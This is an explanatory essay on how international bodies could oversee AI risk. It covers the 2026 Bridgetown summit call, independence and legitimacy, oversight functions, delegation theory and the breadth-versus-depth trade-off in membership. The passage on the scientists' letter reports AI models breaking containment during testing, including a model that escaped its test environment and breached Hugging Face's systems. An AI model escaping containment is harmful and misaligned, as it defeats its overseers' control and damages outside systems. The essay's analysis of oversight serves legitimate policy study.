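# Independent oversight of AI risk by international bodies: how it is designed and how to judge it

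## What is being asked for, and what independence and credibility mean

International oversight of AI risk means examining, on behalf of several states, how developers and governments manage the dangers of artificial intelligence. Overseers report what they find, and may or may not have the power to compel anyone. Most current concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People could misuse them for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and their operators might also lose control of them. No common set of rules covers these models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a US federal process is voluntary, California and the European Union impose binding duties, and each company decides for itself whom it trusts with its most dangerous capabilities.

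### The Bridgetown call

At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The UN hosted the summit with the government of Barbados. "Multilateral" here means that three or more states, or an organisation of states, set up the framework.

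allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, gives a softer version, in which Guterres told journalists at the close of the summit that states should "begin discussions" on a framework. The difference matters for anyone drawing up a timetable, because a year is ample time to agree to talks but little time to design an oversight body. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports the one-year deadline, so he most likely wants talks now and a framework by about November 2027.

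According to UN News, the framework should contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. Știrile ProTV's *Cursa contra cronometru pentru controlul IA. Apelul de ultimă oră al ONU* reports that Guterres suggested states could start by agreeing on common safety measures, a testing regime and minimum requirements for independent oversight. Neither list specifies who would do the overseeing or what powers they would have.

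Three days before the summit, Guterres's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had been clearer about what the proposal leaves out. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), describing a framework that countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres's opening speech, as WAM (2026) reported it, fits that description. He did not assume that one model suits every country, and he wanted comparable assessments, a common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents.

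"Oversight" can therefore mean two different jobs. On Gill's account, national institutions would do most of the work, and an international body might mainly check that their methods are sound and their results comparable. The UN News list includes independent evaluation of advanced models, which seems closer to direct scrutiny of what developers build. A drafter has to know which job the sponsors mean, because checking national institutions' work needs the cooperation of many governments, while evaluating models directly needs that of a few companies.

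The summit did not decide the matter. Its organisers had planned for pledges and calls to action, with no negotiated text, and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. According to Xinhua, the resulting Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

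The UN General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. Biometric Update describes it as a way to build political support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in which every government has a seat. The Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will be in office for nearly all of the year he set.

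### Parallel calls, and the objections

Norway and Finland had launched an appeal of their own on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office, calls for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for qualified outside evaluators. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another, and asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking whether a state or developer does what it has declared or promised) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch,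 and by 20 November 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

Companies as well as states signed France's version, the Paris Call of 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating risks and to publishing non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and developers commit to giving qualified independent experts access. The signatories plan to use existing mechanisms and to study an additional one for sharing information, whereas Norway and Finland want states to consider a new institution. Six states signed at first, as dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Risiken* (2026). At Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

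Singapore has gone further than any of these by proposing a treaty, a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, supports the idea and wants the General Assembly to pass a resolution that starts negotiations. The Bridgetown proposal is therefore among the more modest that governments have put forward, which may help it survive.

In September, President Donald Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Later that month he brought together technology executives, who signed a voluntary agreement on self-regulation. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have asked for a slowdown, while those of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

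AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the diplomatic route is too slow. Responding to the Norway-Finland call, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the EU and the US could restrain them today by enforcing existing laws. His objection about time is weaker against a framework that is not a treaty, but the concern about enforcement grows, because whatever states can agree on in a year will probably bind nobody. His argument also offers little to a country that hosts no developer and has no law that applies to one.

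### Independence from whom

All these texts call for independent evaluation or oversight, but the term is incomplete without specifying whom the body is independent of, because a body free of one influence can still be wholly dependent on another.

An international oversight body most obviously needs independence from states. A government that hosts developers may want a mild finding about their models, or a harsh one about a rival's. It may also act on evidence that nobody else can examine. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction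 and how anyone could review it. The directive may have been right, but a hospital or ministry abroad that lost access had no outside body to ask whether it was.

An oversight body's independence from industry depends on who funds it, who works for it and where its staff hope to work next. Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year, or whose institute depends on a developer's grants, has a reason to be lenient. An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees or those who fund it, so a foundation or a friendly government can capture it, just as a company can.

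Independence from the body's own secretariat, the permanent officials who prepare its meetings, draft its texts and manage its budget, is discussed less often. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who assess evidence for member states. A UN press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), describes them as independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN itself. Independence from the UN matters because Guterres maintains that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI governance, and experts who rely on UN staff for their drafts should be able to conclude that it does not.

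An overseer can also depend on the developer for evidence. OpenAI, for example, rates its own models against the "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity thresholds it set. If an overseer receives such a rating and cannot repeat the tests behind it, its finding is essentially OpenAI's, regardless of who appointed the overseer or who funds it. This may be the hardest kind of dependence to remove in AI, because the developer is the first to hold the models, test logs and incident records.

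A further distinction, between formal and actual independence, applies to all of these. Formal independence is the protection from outside direction that founders write into a body's rules on appointment, tenure, budget and voting. Actual independence is how freely the body sets its agenda, gathers evidence and publishes findings in practice. Members of the UN's panel have the formal protections of fixed terms and service in a personal capacity. A member could still soften a paragraph after a call from their government, so judging actual independence requires evidence of how members behave.

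Formal and actual independence don't always match. A body with strong formal protections may still be timid, while one with weak protections may resist pressure because its chair is stubborn. States that judge a draft framework in 2027 will be able to assess only formal independence, since a new body has no conduct to inspect. That is a good reason to write into the rules a way to check actual independence later.

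### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Guterres asked for oversight that is both independent and credible. A body is credible to the extent that those who must rely on its findings have good reason to believe them. Its independence is one such reason, and its skill and access are others.

To judge an AI model credibly, an independent body also needs the skill to test it and access to it. Suppose a low-income country sets up a safety office that is independent of companies and foreign powers but cannot test frontier models. Its verdict on such a model would be honest but nearly worthless. Gill pointed out before the summit that many countries cannot test models developed by others. He cited World Bank figures on a related skill: high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six. Even the best experts have the same problem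 if they lack access to a model. The UN's panel produces an assessment, meaning that it reviews published and submitted evidence but does no tests or inspections of its own. Readers may have every reason to trust the panel on what the literature shows, but its independence does not qualify it to say whether an unreleased model's safeguards hold. That requires an evaluation, which means directly testing a model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour.

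A body is legitimate when those affected accept that it has the right to do what it does. The panel shows that a body's legitimacy can be disputed for reasons unrelated to its credibility. When the General Assembly appointed the 40 members, 117 states voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained. The United States was one of the two opponents. According to the UN's record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States objected to the UN taking up the subject at all, so a better report from better scientists would not answer the objection. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, took nearly the opposite view, that developing countries need international frameworks that guarantee them a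 fair part in governing AI. The vote favoured Uruguay's side, but many of the leading developers are in the United States, and the vote does not give the panel access to their laboratories.

Researchers on environmental policy met the same problem earlier. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003) asked why some scientific advice changes what people do and some does not. They found that advice tends to work when its users see it as credible, salient and legitimate. They call advice credible when its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, salient when it is relevant to the decision the user faces, and legitimate when those who produced it were unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly. Legitimacy in this sense is narrower than acceptance of a body's right to act, though it is a common reason for accepting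 that right.

Cash and colleagues argue that efforts to strengthen one of these qualities often weaken the others. If every member state may comment on a finding before publication, more states will accept the process. But the finding will come out later, perhaps months after the model went on sale, and outsiders will wonder what was cut in response to the comments. Their cases came from fields such as farming, water and climate forecasting, where the experts could mostly collect their own data. An overseer of AI must get much of its evidence from companies that have reasons to withhold it, so the trade-offs may well be more severe than in those cases.

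Their test is about perception, and people can accept a bad institution or reject a good one. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an institution deserves acceptance. They separate the sociological sense of the word, in which people believe that an institution has the right to rule, from the normative sense, in which it has that right. The consent of states is not enough for them, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have no real choice. Nor do they demand a global democracy, which nobody knows how to build. They propose a standard that falls between the two:

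- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It delivers benefits that people could not get without it, and does not fall far short of a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct matches its own stated goals and procedures.
- It makes reliable information available, so that outsiders can check its conduct and contest its aims.

This list makes several disputes over AI oversight easier to classify. Spielkamp's complaint concerns comparative benefit, because he thinks that properly enforcing existing law would do more. The American vote bears on consent, although other democracies, including Canada, Australia and the members of the European Union, welcomed the panel. A body that advertised its independence but let a funder choose its topics would fail on integrity by its own standard, even if nobody proved any of its findings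 false. The demand for checkable information is especially awkward for AI, because an overseer should sometimes keep the details of a dangerous capability secret.

Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that make rules and attach consequences to breaking them. A body that only examines and reports claims less authority, and it seems fair to ask less of it. But its authority could grow. Macron argued at Bridgetown that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets. If governments adopted that condition and treated an overseer's report as settling whether a company had kept to the principles, the body would in effect be governing, and companies and states could reasonably hold it to the full standard.

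## Deciding what the body supervises and what powers it has

An oversight body's mandate is the part of its founding text that sets out its tasks, whom it may examine and what it may do about its findings. Founders should settle the mandate before membership, appointments or money, because the body's task determines whose influence threatens its independence. Scientists who review published studies mainly have to withstand pressure from governments that object to a passage. Engineers who test models need developers to give them access, while auditors of national regulators report on the governments that pay their salaries. A rule against hiring serving officials would help to protect the auditors but not the engineers, who depend on developers.

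### Functions, from the least to the most intrusive

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight things that international bodies could do about AI. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier models, and giving more countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. Developing models and widening access to them are not oversight, because neither involves examining what others do.

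*International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models and lists the existing organisations each model is based on. Together, the two surveys provide precedents for most of the functions that count as oversight. Pressure on an oversight body tends to come from those who control something it needs.

| Function | Usual or closest precedent | Outside pressure it is most exposed to |
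|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Governments that want a conclusion softened |
| Setting standards | International Organization for Standardization; International Civil Aviation Organization | Companies that supply the expertise and will have to comply |
| Keeping an incident register | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Developers and home governments that would rather not report |
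| Evaluating models | No close international one; nationally, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Developers and home governments that can withhold access |
| Auditing states | International Maritime Organization; Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | The member states under audit |
| Inspecting developers | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Home governments that guard secrets, and rivals that want them |
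| Imposing consequences | UN Security Council, acting on IAEA referrals | Powerful states and those that trade with them |

Scientists can start assessing evidence without anyone's permission, but they may have little to assess. Maas and Villalobos cite an argument by Bak-Coleman and others that a panel on digital technologies would face more difficulty than the climate and biodiversity panels, because researchers often cannot access the data. On standards, they cite von Ingersleben's finding that experts from the United States and China readily work together in technical standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards. If that still holds, a new body would do better to begin with a narrow standard, such as how to isolate a model during testing, than with a code of principles.

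An incident register's usefulness depends on how it defines an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition for use within a single country. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. This definition allows events to be reported before they cause harm. But the developer writes the claims, and it is hard to show that an event has weakened a vague claim. An international register would also depend on national agencies to pass on the reports they receive.

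Evaluation requires the developer's cooperation and, in practice, the consent of the developer's government. AISI tests frontier models for the British government, but in 2026 the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving it early access to their models for safety testing. The administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to Reuters in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An international evaluator could be blocked in the same way unless the governments that host developers promised not to obstruct it. A promise from a government that hosts no developers would give the evaluator very little protection.

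Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, from self-reporting to audits of national rules to inspections of large data centres. Some of these jobs interfere with each other when one body does them, even if combining them might save money. Developers will probably report fewer accidents to a register if the office that runs it can also have their products barred from a market.

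### Why states delegate, and why they hold back

Every function in the table requires states to hand over some authority. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), the political scientists Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney set out a theory of when states do this. A principal, here a group of states, conditionally grants authority to an agent, here an international organisation, and can take it back. States delegate when the agent has skills that each of them would find expensive to build alone, when they need someone to settle disputes, or when they want others to believe a promise. The agent may do less than they asked or pursue its own aims, so states write narrow rules, demand reports, choose officials they trust and keep control of the budget.

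Countries have two reasons to delegate AI oversight to an international body: to share expertise and to make their promises credible. Few countries can afford a team that tests frontier models, so sharing one makes sense. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no developer can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Governments that suspect one another of racing ahead have much the same problem.

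National security is the main reason to limit the body's powers. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), noted that weaponised AI and some kinds of data mining directly affect it. They still concluded that an organisation with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce would suit AI better than a looser arrangement, since one country's AI policy affects others. Yet their proposed organisation would start as a forum for debate and take on regulation only as support grew. This seems realistic about what states will accept, though the body would lack regulatory powers during the most dangerous years.

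In "Two Logics of Delegation" (2001), Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, argued that such bodies should not all be treated as agents, because states delegate for different reasons. States that delegate to save effort want an agent who shares their preferences and follows instructions. But if they delegate to make a promise credible, an obedient agent is useless, because everyone knows that the states can order it to change its decisions. They need a trustee, who has independent authority and whom they cannot instruct. For example, an independent central bank makes a promise of low inflation believable because ministers cannot order it to cut interest rates before an election.

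An AI oversight body needs to follow its member states' instructions on some matters and act as an independent trustee on others. States can reasonably have the final say on standards, since they will have to write them into law and defend them at home. But a finding that a model's safeguards failed, or that a member does not enforce its own rules, is useful only if the body reached it independently. Founders could let member states decide the mandate, the total budget and the date of the next review, but forbid them to instruct anyone on an individual finding. The time between reviews also matters, because staff who face a vote on their future every two years may soften findings to avoid angering members.

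### Supervising states or supervising companies

A body that supervises companies gets first-hand evidence, and it could plausibly examine every company that builds frontier models because there are only a handful. A body that supervises states can check whether a country has suitable laws and a competent regulator, but it may never see a model. However, only a state can fine a company or revoke its licence, and few governments will willingly admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable laboratories.

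In other industries, some international bodies oversee companies and others oversee states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the Forest Stewardship Council's system, in which more than forty certification bodies audit forestry firms and projects against the council's standards, and a single accreditation body audits the certifiers. The International Maritime Organization audits states. It has no enforcement powers, but if a country breaks its main standards, foreign ports may detain that country's ships or refuse them entry.

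For AI, Trager and colleagues prefer to supervise states. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave firms to national regulators. It would cover civilian AI only, and work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies. In the authors' example, states would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
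2. It checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
3. Members prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them.
4. In a stricter version, a state has to have these prohibitions in its own law before it can obtain certification.

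The fourth step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules burdens the members that do it, so each would rather leave it to the others. If every member's law already contains the ban, punishment happens by default, and governments that want to spare the offender have to change the rules.

The design has several advantages. Access to large markets gives states a selfish reason to join, and Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. Home regulators deal with the leading laboratories, so inspectors from rival countries stay out of them. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms as a service, which would also make the country's assurances more credible. Hans Blix, when he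 ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's and remarked that a sign saying the owner had done the inspection might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues think that states could set all this up without granting the organisation special authority by treaty, and that they should aim to agree on its structure within six months of a summit, half the time that Guterres has allowed.

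The paper acknowledges three weaknesses. First, powerful states have less of a common interest in AI than in nuclear power or aviation, and some may use the organisation to learn about their rivals' best companies. Second, the standards could leak secrets. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models ten times more efficiently. The threshold of 10²⁴ operations would then be too high, but explaining why to an international committee could give the discovery away. Third, if one or two of the largest markets left the stricter version, others might follow, and the ban would lose most of its force.

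Trager and colleagues may underestimate how hard it is to trace the AI in a product, though they admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. A customs officer cannot tell whether the engineers behind a car's braking software used a model from an uncertified country, whereas a port inspector can see which flag a ship flies. Because most industries now use AI, the import rule, read literally, would cover an enormous share of trade. A ban on selling the models themselves would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

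The proposal also assumes that countries with leading developers will regulate them. In the United States the federal process is voluntary, so an honest certifier would probably have to refuse the country a certificate. Other members would then have to bar American AI, on which many of their own companies depend, or ignore the refusal. Ignoring it could ruin the organisation's credibility in its first year.

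Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and leading AI companies would benefit from a design that keeps international inspectors out of them. That does not make the argument wrong, and people without that interest have reached similar conclusions. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for example, also calls for an international body to audit safety regulation across jurisdictions, with market access as one possible incentive to comply.

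### The scientists' letter, and the case against a new body

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Reuters reported that they called for an international body to set industry-wide containment standards, meaning rules that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. The body would also keep a register of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists wanted developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first, under independent oversight, and to adopt strict containment standards immediately while governments work on a formal regime.

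David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that it was prompted by models breaking containment during testing (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). In the summer, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other companies had disclosed similar incidents.

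Standards and a register are among the less intrusive functions, so this body would ask less of states than Trager and colleagues' organisation. Its scope is not entirely clear. Reuters wrote of "significant" incidents, whereas BetaKit reported that the scientists want developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure. The broader rule would leave developers less room to dismiss an embarrassing failure as insignificant. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, but the reported proposals include no penalties. The signatories apparently expect governments to compel developers to comply. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more powerful "technology stability board", which would receive incident reports and also regulate testing, evaluation and release.

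Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. She may be right about the EU, which has its own regulator and a market that developers want to sell in. Governments elsewhere would still depend on the EU to find out what had happened and share that information.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The scientists who signed concede much of this. According to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger isolation could have prevented.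 But containment standards are meant to address bad engineering, and people whose systems a model has broken into will not much care whether the cause was the model's abilities or careless testing. LeCun's diagnosis is still a reason against a mandate that covers everything from cyberattacks to human extinction, and it raises the question of whether ordinary security regulators could do the job.

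In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argued that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" to deal with frontier AI. They found that the usual candidates lacked enforceability, agility or applicability. They thought any UN institution should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation to others, because a few companies, mostly American, hold most of the safety expertise and computing power. This is a strong argument against a UN laboratory that tests models, but a weaker one against a register, which needs honest reports more than computing power. Hausenloy and Dennis themselves wanted the UN to submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny.

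States can also proceed without a new body. Maas and Villalobos describe three ways: relying on one jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad, as Virkkunen's position implies; applying existing international law to AI; or adapting existing institutions. They warn that proposals for new organisations often underestimate how strongly states now prefer such routes. As they also report, critics of the IAEA comparison have pointed out that states founded the agency in 1957 but did not give it its strongest verification powers until 1997. If AI oversight is to move faster, the framework could assign standards and a register at the outset and set a date by which members must vote on evaluation and audits.

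## Deciding how many states to admit

Companies in a few countries build nearly all frontier models, but the models will affect every country. The founders of an oversight body could therefore make a case for admitting only the few states that host developers, or for admitting all 193 members of the UN. Diplomats and scholars often describe this as a choice between breadth (how many states an arrangement includes) and depth (how much it demands of them). If they are right, a body open to every state will probably demand very little.

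### The argument that breadth costs depth

The argument runs as follows:

1. More members bring more varied interests.
2. States can refuse to sign, so an agreement settles near what its least willing member will accept.
3. Admitting reluctant states therefore weakens the rules for everyone else.

Admitting more states plausibly makes agreement harder, because their interests vary more. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) observe in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that large numbers make it harder to share the costs and benefits of cooperation, particularly when some states are richer, bigger or more powerful than others. This problem would be severe in AI oversight, because the United States would have to open its most valuable companies to scrutiny, while a country without an AI developer would give up almost nothing and gain some protection.

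The number of members is a poor guide to how much they disagree. Twenty countries that already regulate AI in similar ways might agree more easily than the United States and China would. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 countries launched in 2020, made little progress towards meaningful rules. Even the G7 countries disagreed about what kinds of international instrument to develop.

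To judge whether a new member makes an agreement shallower, we need a measure of depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A good record of compliance therefore proves little, because states can keep nearly all their promises if they only promise what they already meant to do. If an oversight body finds that all of its 150 members comply, its rules may be lax.

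Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper agreements need harsher punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In one of their examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. They can sustain a 5% cut if each threatens to punish cheating for two rounds, but they can't sustain a cut of more than about 37% even if each threatens to punish cheating forever. This example has only two countries, so a small membership evidently doesn't make deep agreements easy. Founders who keep reluctant states out will still have to decide what to do about a member that cheats.

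In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three political scientists studied admission standards and the order in which states join. Gilligan simplifies their model in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and members vote on a single limit for all of them. Under majority voting, the middle member's preferred limit wins. If all eleven states join, that member is the sixth state. If only the five most willing join, it is the third, which prefers a much stricter limit. On this reasoning, an institution should start with a few committed members and admit others as they become willing to accept strict rules.

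Starting small is also risky, because founding decisions are hard to undo. Koremenos and colleagues note that Japan and Germany have modest roles in the UN today because they have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision to leave them out of the Security Council. Countries that host AI developers might not join a body founded by today's strictest regulators, since they would have to accept rules that others wrote. If today's AI powers founded the body instead, it might have no place for a country that starts to build frontier models in 2030. Founders who want to admit states in stages should therefore write the conditions for later admission into the founding agreement, before anyone knows which states those conditions will favour.

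### Testing the argument

Gilligan argues that the trade-off depends on an often unstated assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose two countries want to clean up a sea they share with a third, which cares much less about it. If all three must accept the same limit, the third country will weaken it. But if each can have its own limit, the two keen countries gain nothing by relaxing theirs, because the reluctant country wants to pollute more itself but doesn't want its neighbours to. All three are better off if the reluctant country cuts a little and the others cut a lot.

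To show this formally, Gilligan models a negotiation in which one state proposes an emissions limit for each of the others, offering each just enough to make it sign and comply. In one example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2 units, while a treaty that excludes the fifth state reduces it to about 3.5. Under the smaller treaty, the fifth state still emits two units, and three of the other four emit 0.33 units each, compared with 0.11 under the broader treaty. These three cut more under the broader treaty because the fifth state's participation benefits everyone, which lets the proposer ask more of them. Only the proposer cuts slightly more under the smaller treaty.

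Gilligan acknowledges that the model has a serious limitation. It assumes that a treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so no state can stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. In the example, the fifth state would be better off if the others made a treaty without it. Real treaties rarely require every relevant state to ratify. A government that hosts a frontier developer has much the same temptation to stay outside, since it could let other countries slow their companies down while its own catches up or pulls ahead.

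For AI, the number of states to admit depends largely on which rules must be the same for every member. States' obligations can differ. A country with frontier laboratories could promise to let outsiders test models before release, while a country without any could promise to report incidents and act on warnings. But a register needs one definition of an incident, an evaluator needs common methods to produce comparable results, and the body can have only one rule for approving a report. Reluctant members can do the most damage when these shared rules are being decided, so founders would be wise to settle as many of them as possible before admitting other states.

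Most of the evidence on real treaties comes from environmental agreements. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) begins with the Mediterranean Plan, an example from Downs and colleagues. The plan's members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased. To find out whether such cases are typical, Bernauer and colleagues collected data on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They treated depth as several features of a treaty's design and compared each with the number of countries that ratified the treaty.

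Bernauer and colleagues expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to discourage countries from ratifying treaties. Specific obligations did reduce ratification, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that offered assistance, such as money or technology for poorer members, attracted substantially more countries. Procedures for settling disputes also increased ratification. The researchers conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

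Even the effect of specific obligations may not be robust. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the research, reported that it was minor and statistically insignificant. A larger problem is that the data include only treaties that governments managed to negotiate. Bernauer and colleagues accept that the hardest problems may never get that far, so their sample could consist largely of easier ones. Governments that ratify an environmental treaty also do not usually expect foreign experts to examine their most valuable commercial secrets. The finding that monitoring doesn't deter members is encouraging for an incident register, but I would not rely on it for laboratory inspections.

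Evidence from trade gives weaker support to sceptics of a tradeoff between breadth and depth. Gilligan cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1947 with 23 members and soon admitted highly protectionist India, as a case where nobody worried that adding members would make an agreement shallower. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines what happened afterwards with a gravity model, which economists use to predict how much two countries will trade. It finds that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), had their strongest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. The effect declined as more countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. Much else about world trade changed over those decades, so new members may not have caused the decline, but the founders' lack of worry does not show that there was no tradeoff.

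### A worked example

In this invented example, seven states want the outside testing of frontier models to have a strictness of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. The state that wants 2 has 50% of the world's frontier computing, the state that wants 3 has 25%, and the other five have 5% each. Each state will voluntarily accept testing up to the strictness it wants, but no stricter. An arrangement's score is its strictness multiplied by the share of computing it covers.

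| Arrangement | Strictness | Computing covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, by unanimity | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| All seven, by a vote of five | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Vote of five, but the largest state leaves | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Vote of five, but the two largest leave | 5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| The three strictest alone | 7 | 15% | 1.05 |
| The two largest alone | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| All seven, each at the level it wants | 2 to 9 | 100% | 3.5 |

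Both small clubs score lower than the weakest agreement among all seven states. The three strictest states have strong rules but almost no computing to apply them to. This result depends on how concentrated the computing is. If each state had a seventh of it, the three strictest alone would score 3.0 and beat unanimity. Starting with a few committed states may therefore suit a problem to which many countries contribute about equally, but frontier AI is not currently such a problem.

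Majority voting gives the best score but also the most fragile one, because the two largest states have to accept much stricter rules than they want and nothing in the example stops them from leaving. Voting still beats unanimity if only the largest state leaves, but if both leave, the remaining five would have done better to accept the weak unanimous rule. A drafter who proposes majority voting should therefore have a reason to think that at least one of the two will stay.

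The last row applies Gilligan's point about different obligations. This arrangement scores better than unanimity and gives no state a reason to leave. But if each state only promises what it would have done anyway, the agreement has no depth by Downs and colleagues' definition, whatever its score. To achieve anything, each member would have to accept somewhat more than it wants in exchange for the others doing the same.

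In the example, doubling the strictness is exactly as valuable as doubling the coverage, although a single dangerous model outside the rules might undo the benefit of covering all the rest. The example also leaves out cheating, changes in who has the computing, and the money or market access that could persuade a reluctant state to stay. Countries without frontier computing carry no weight, so by this measure admitting 150 of them would add nothing.

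### The case for admitting everyone

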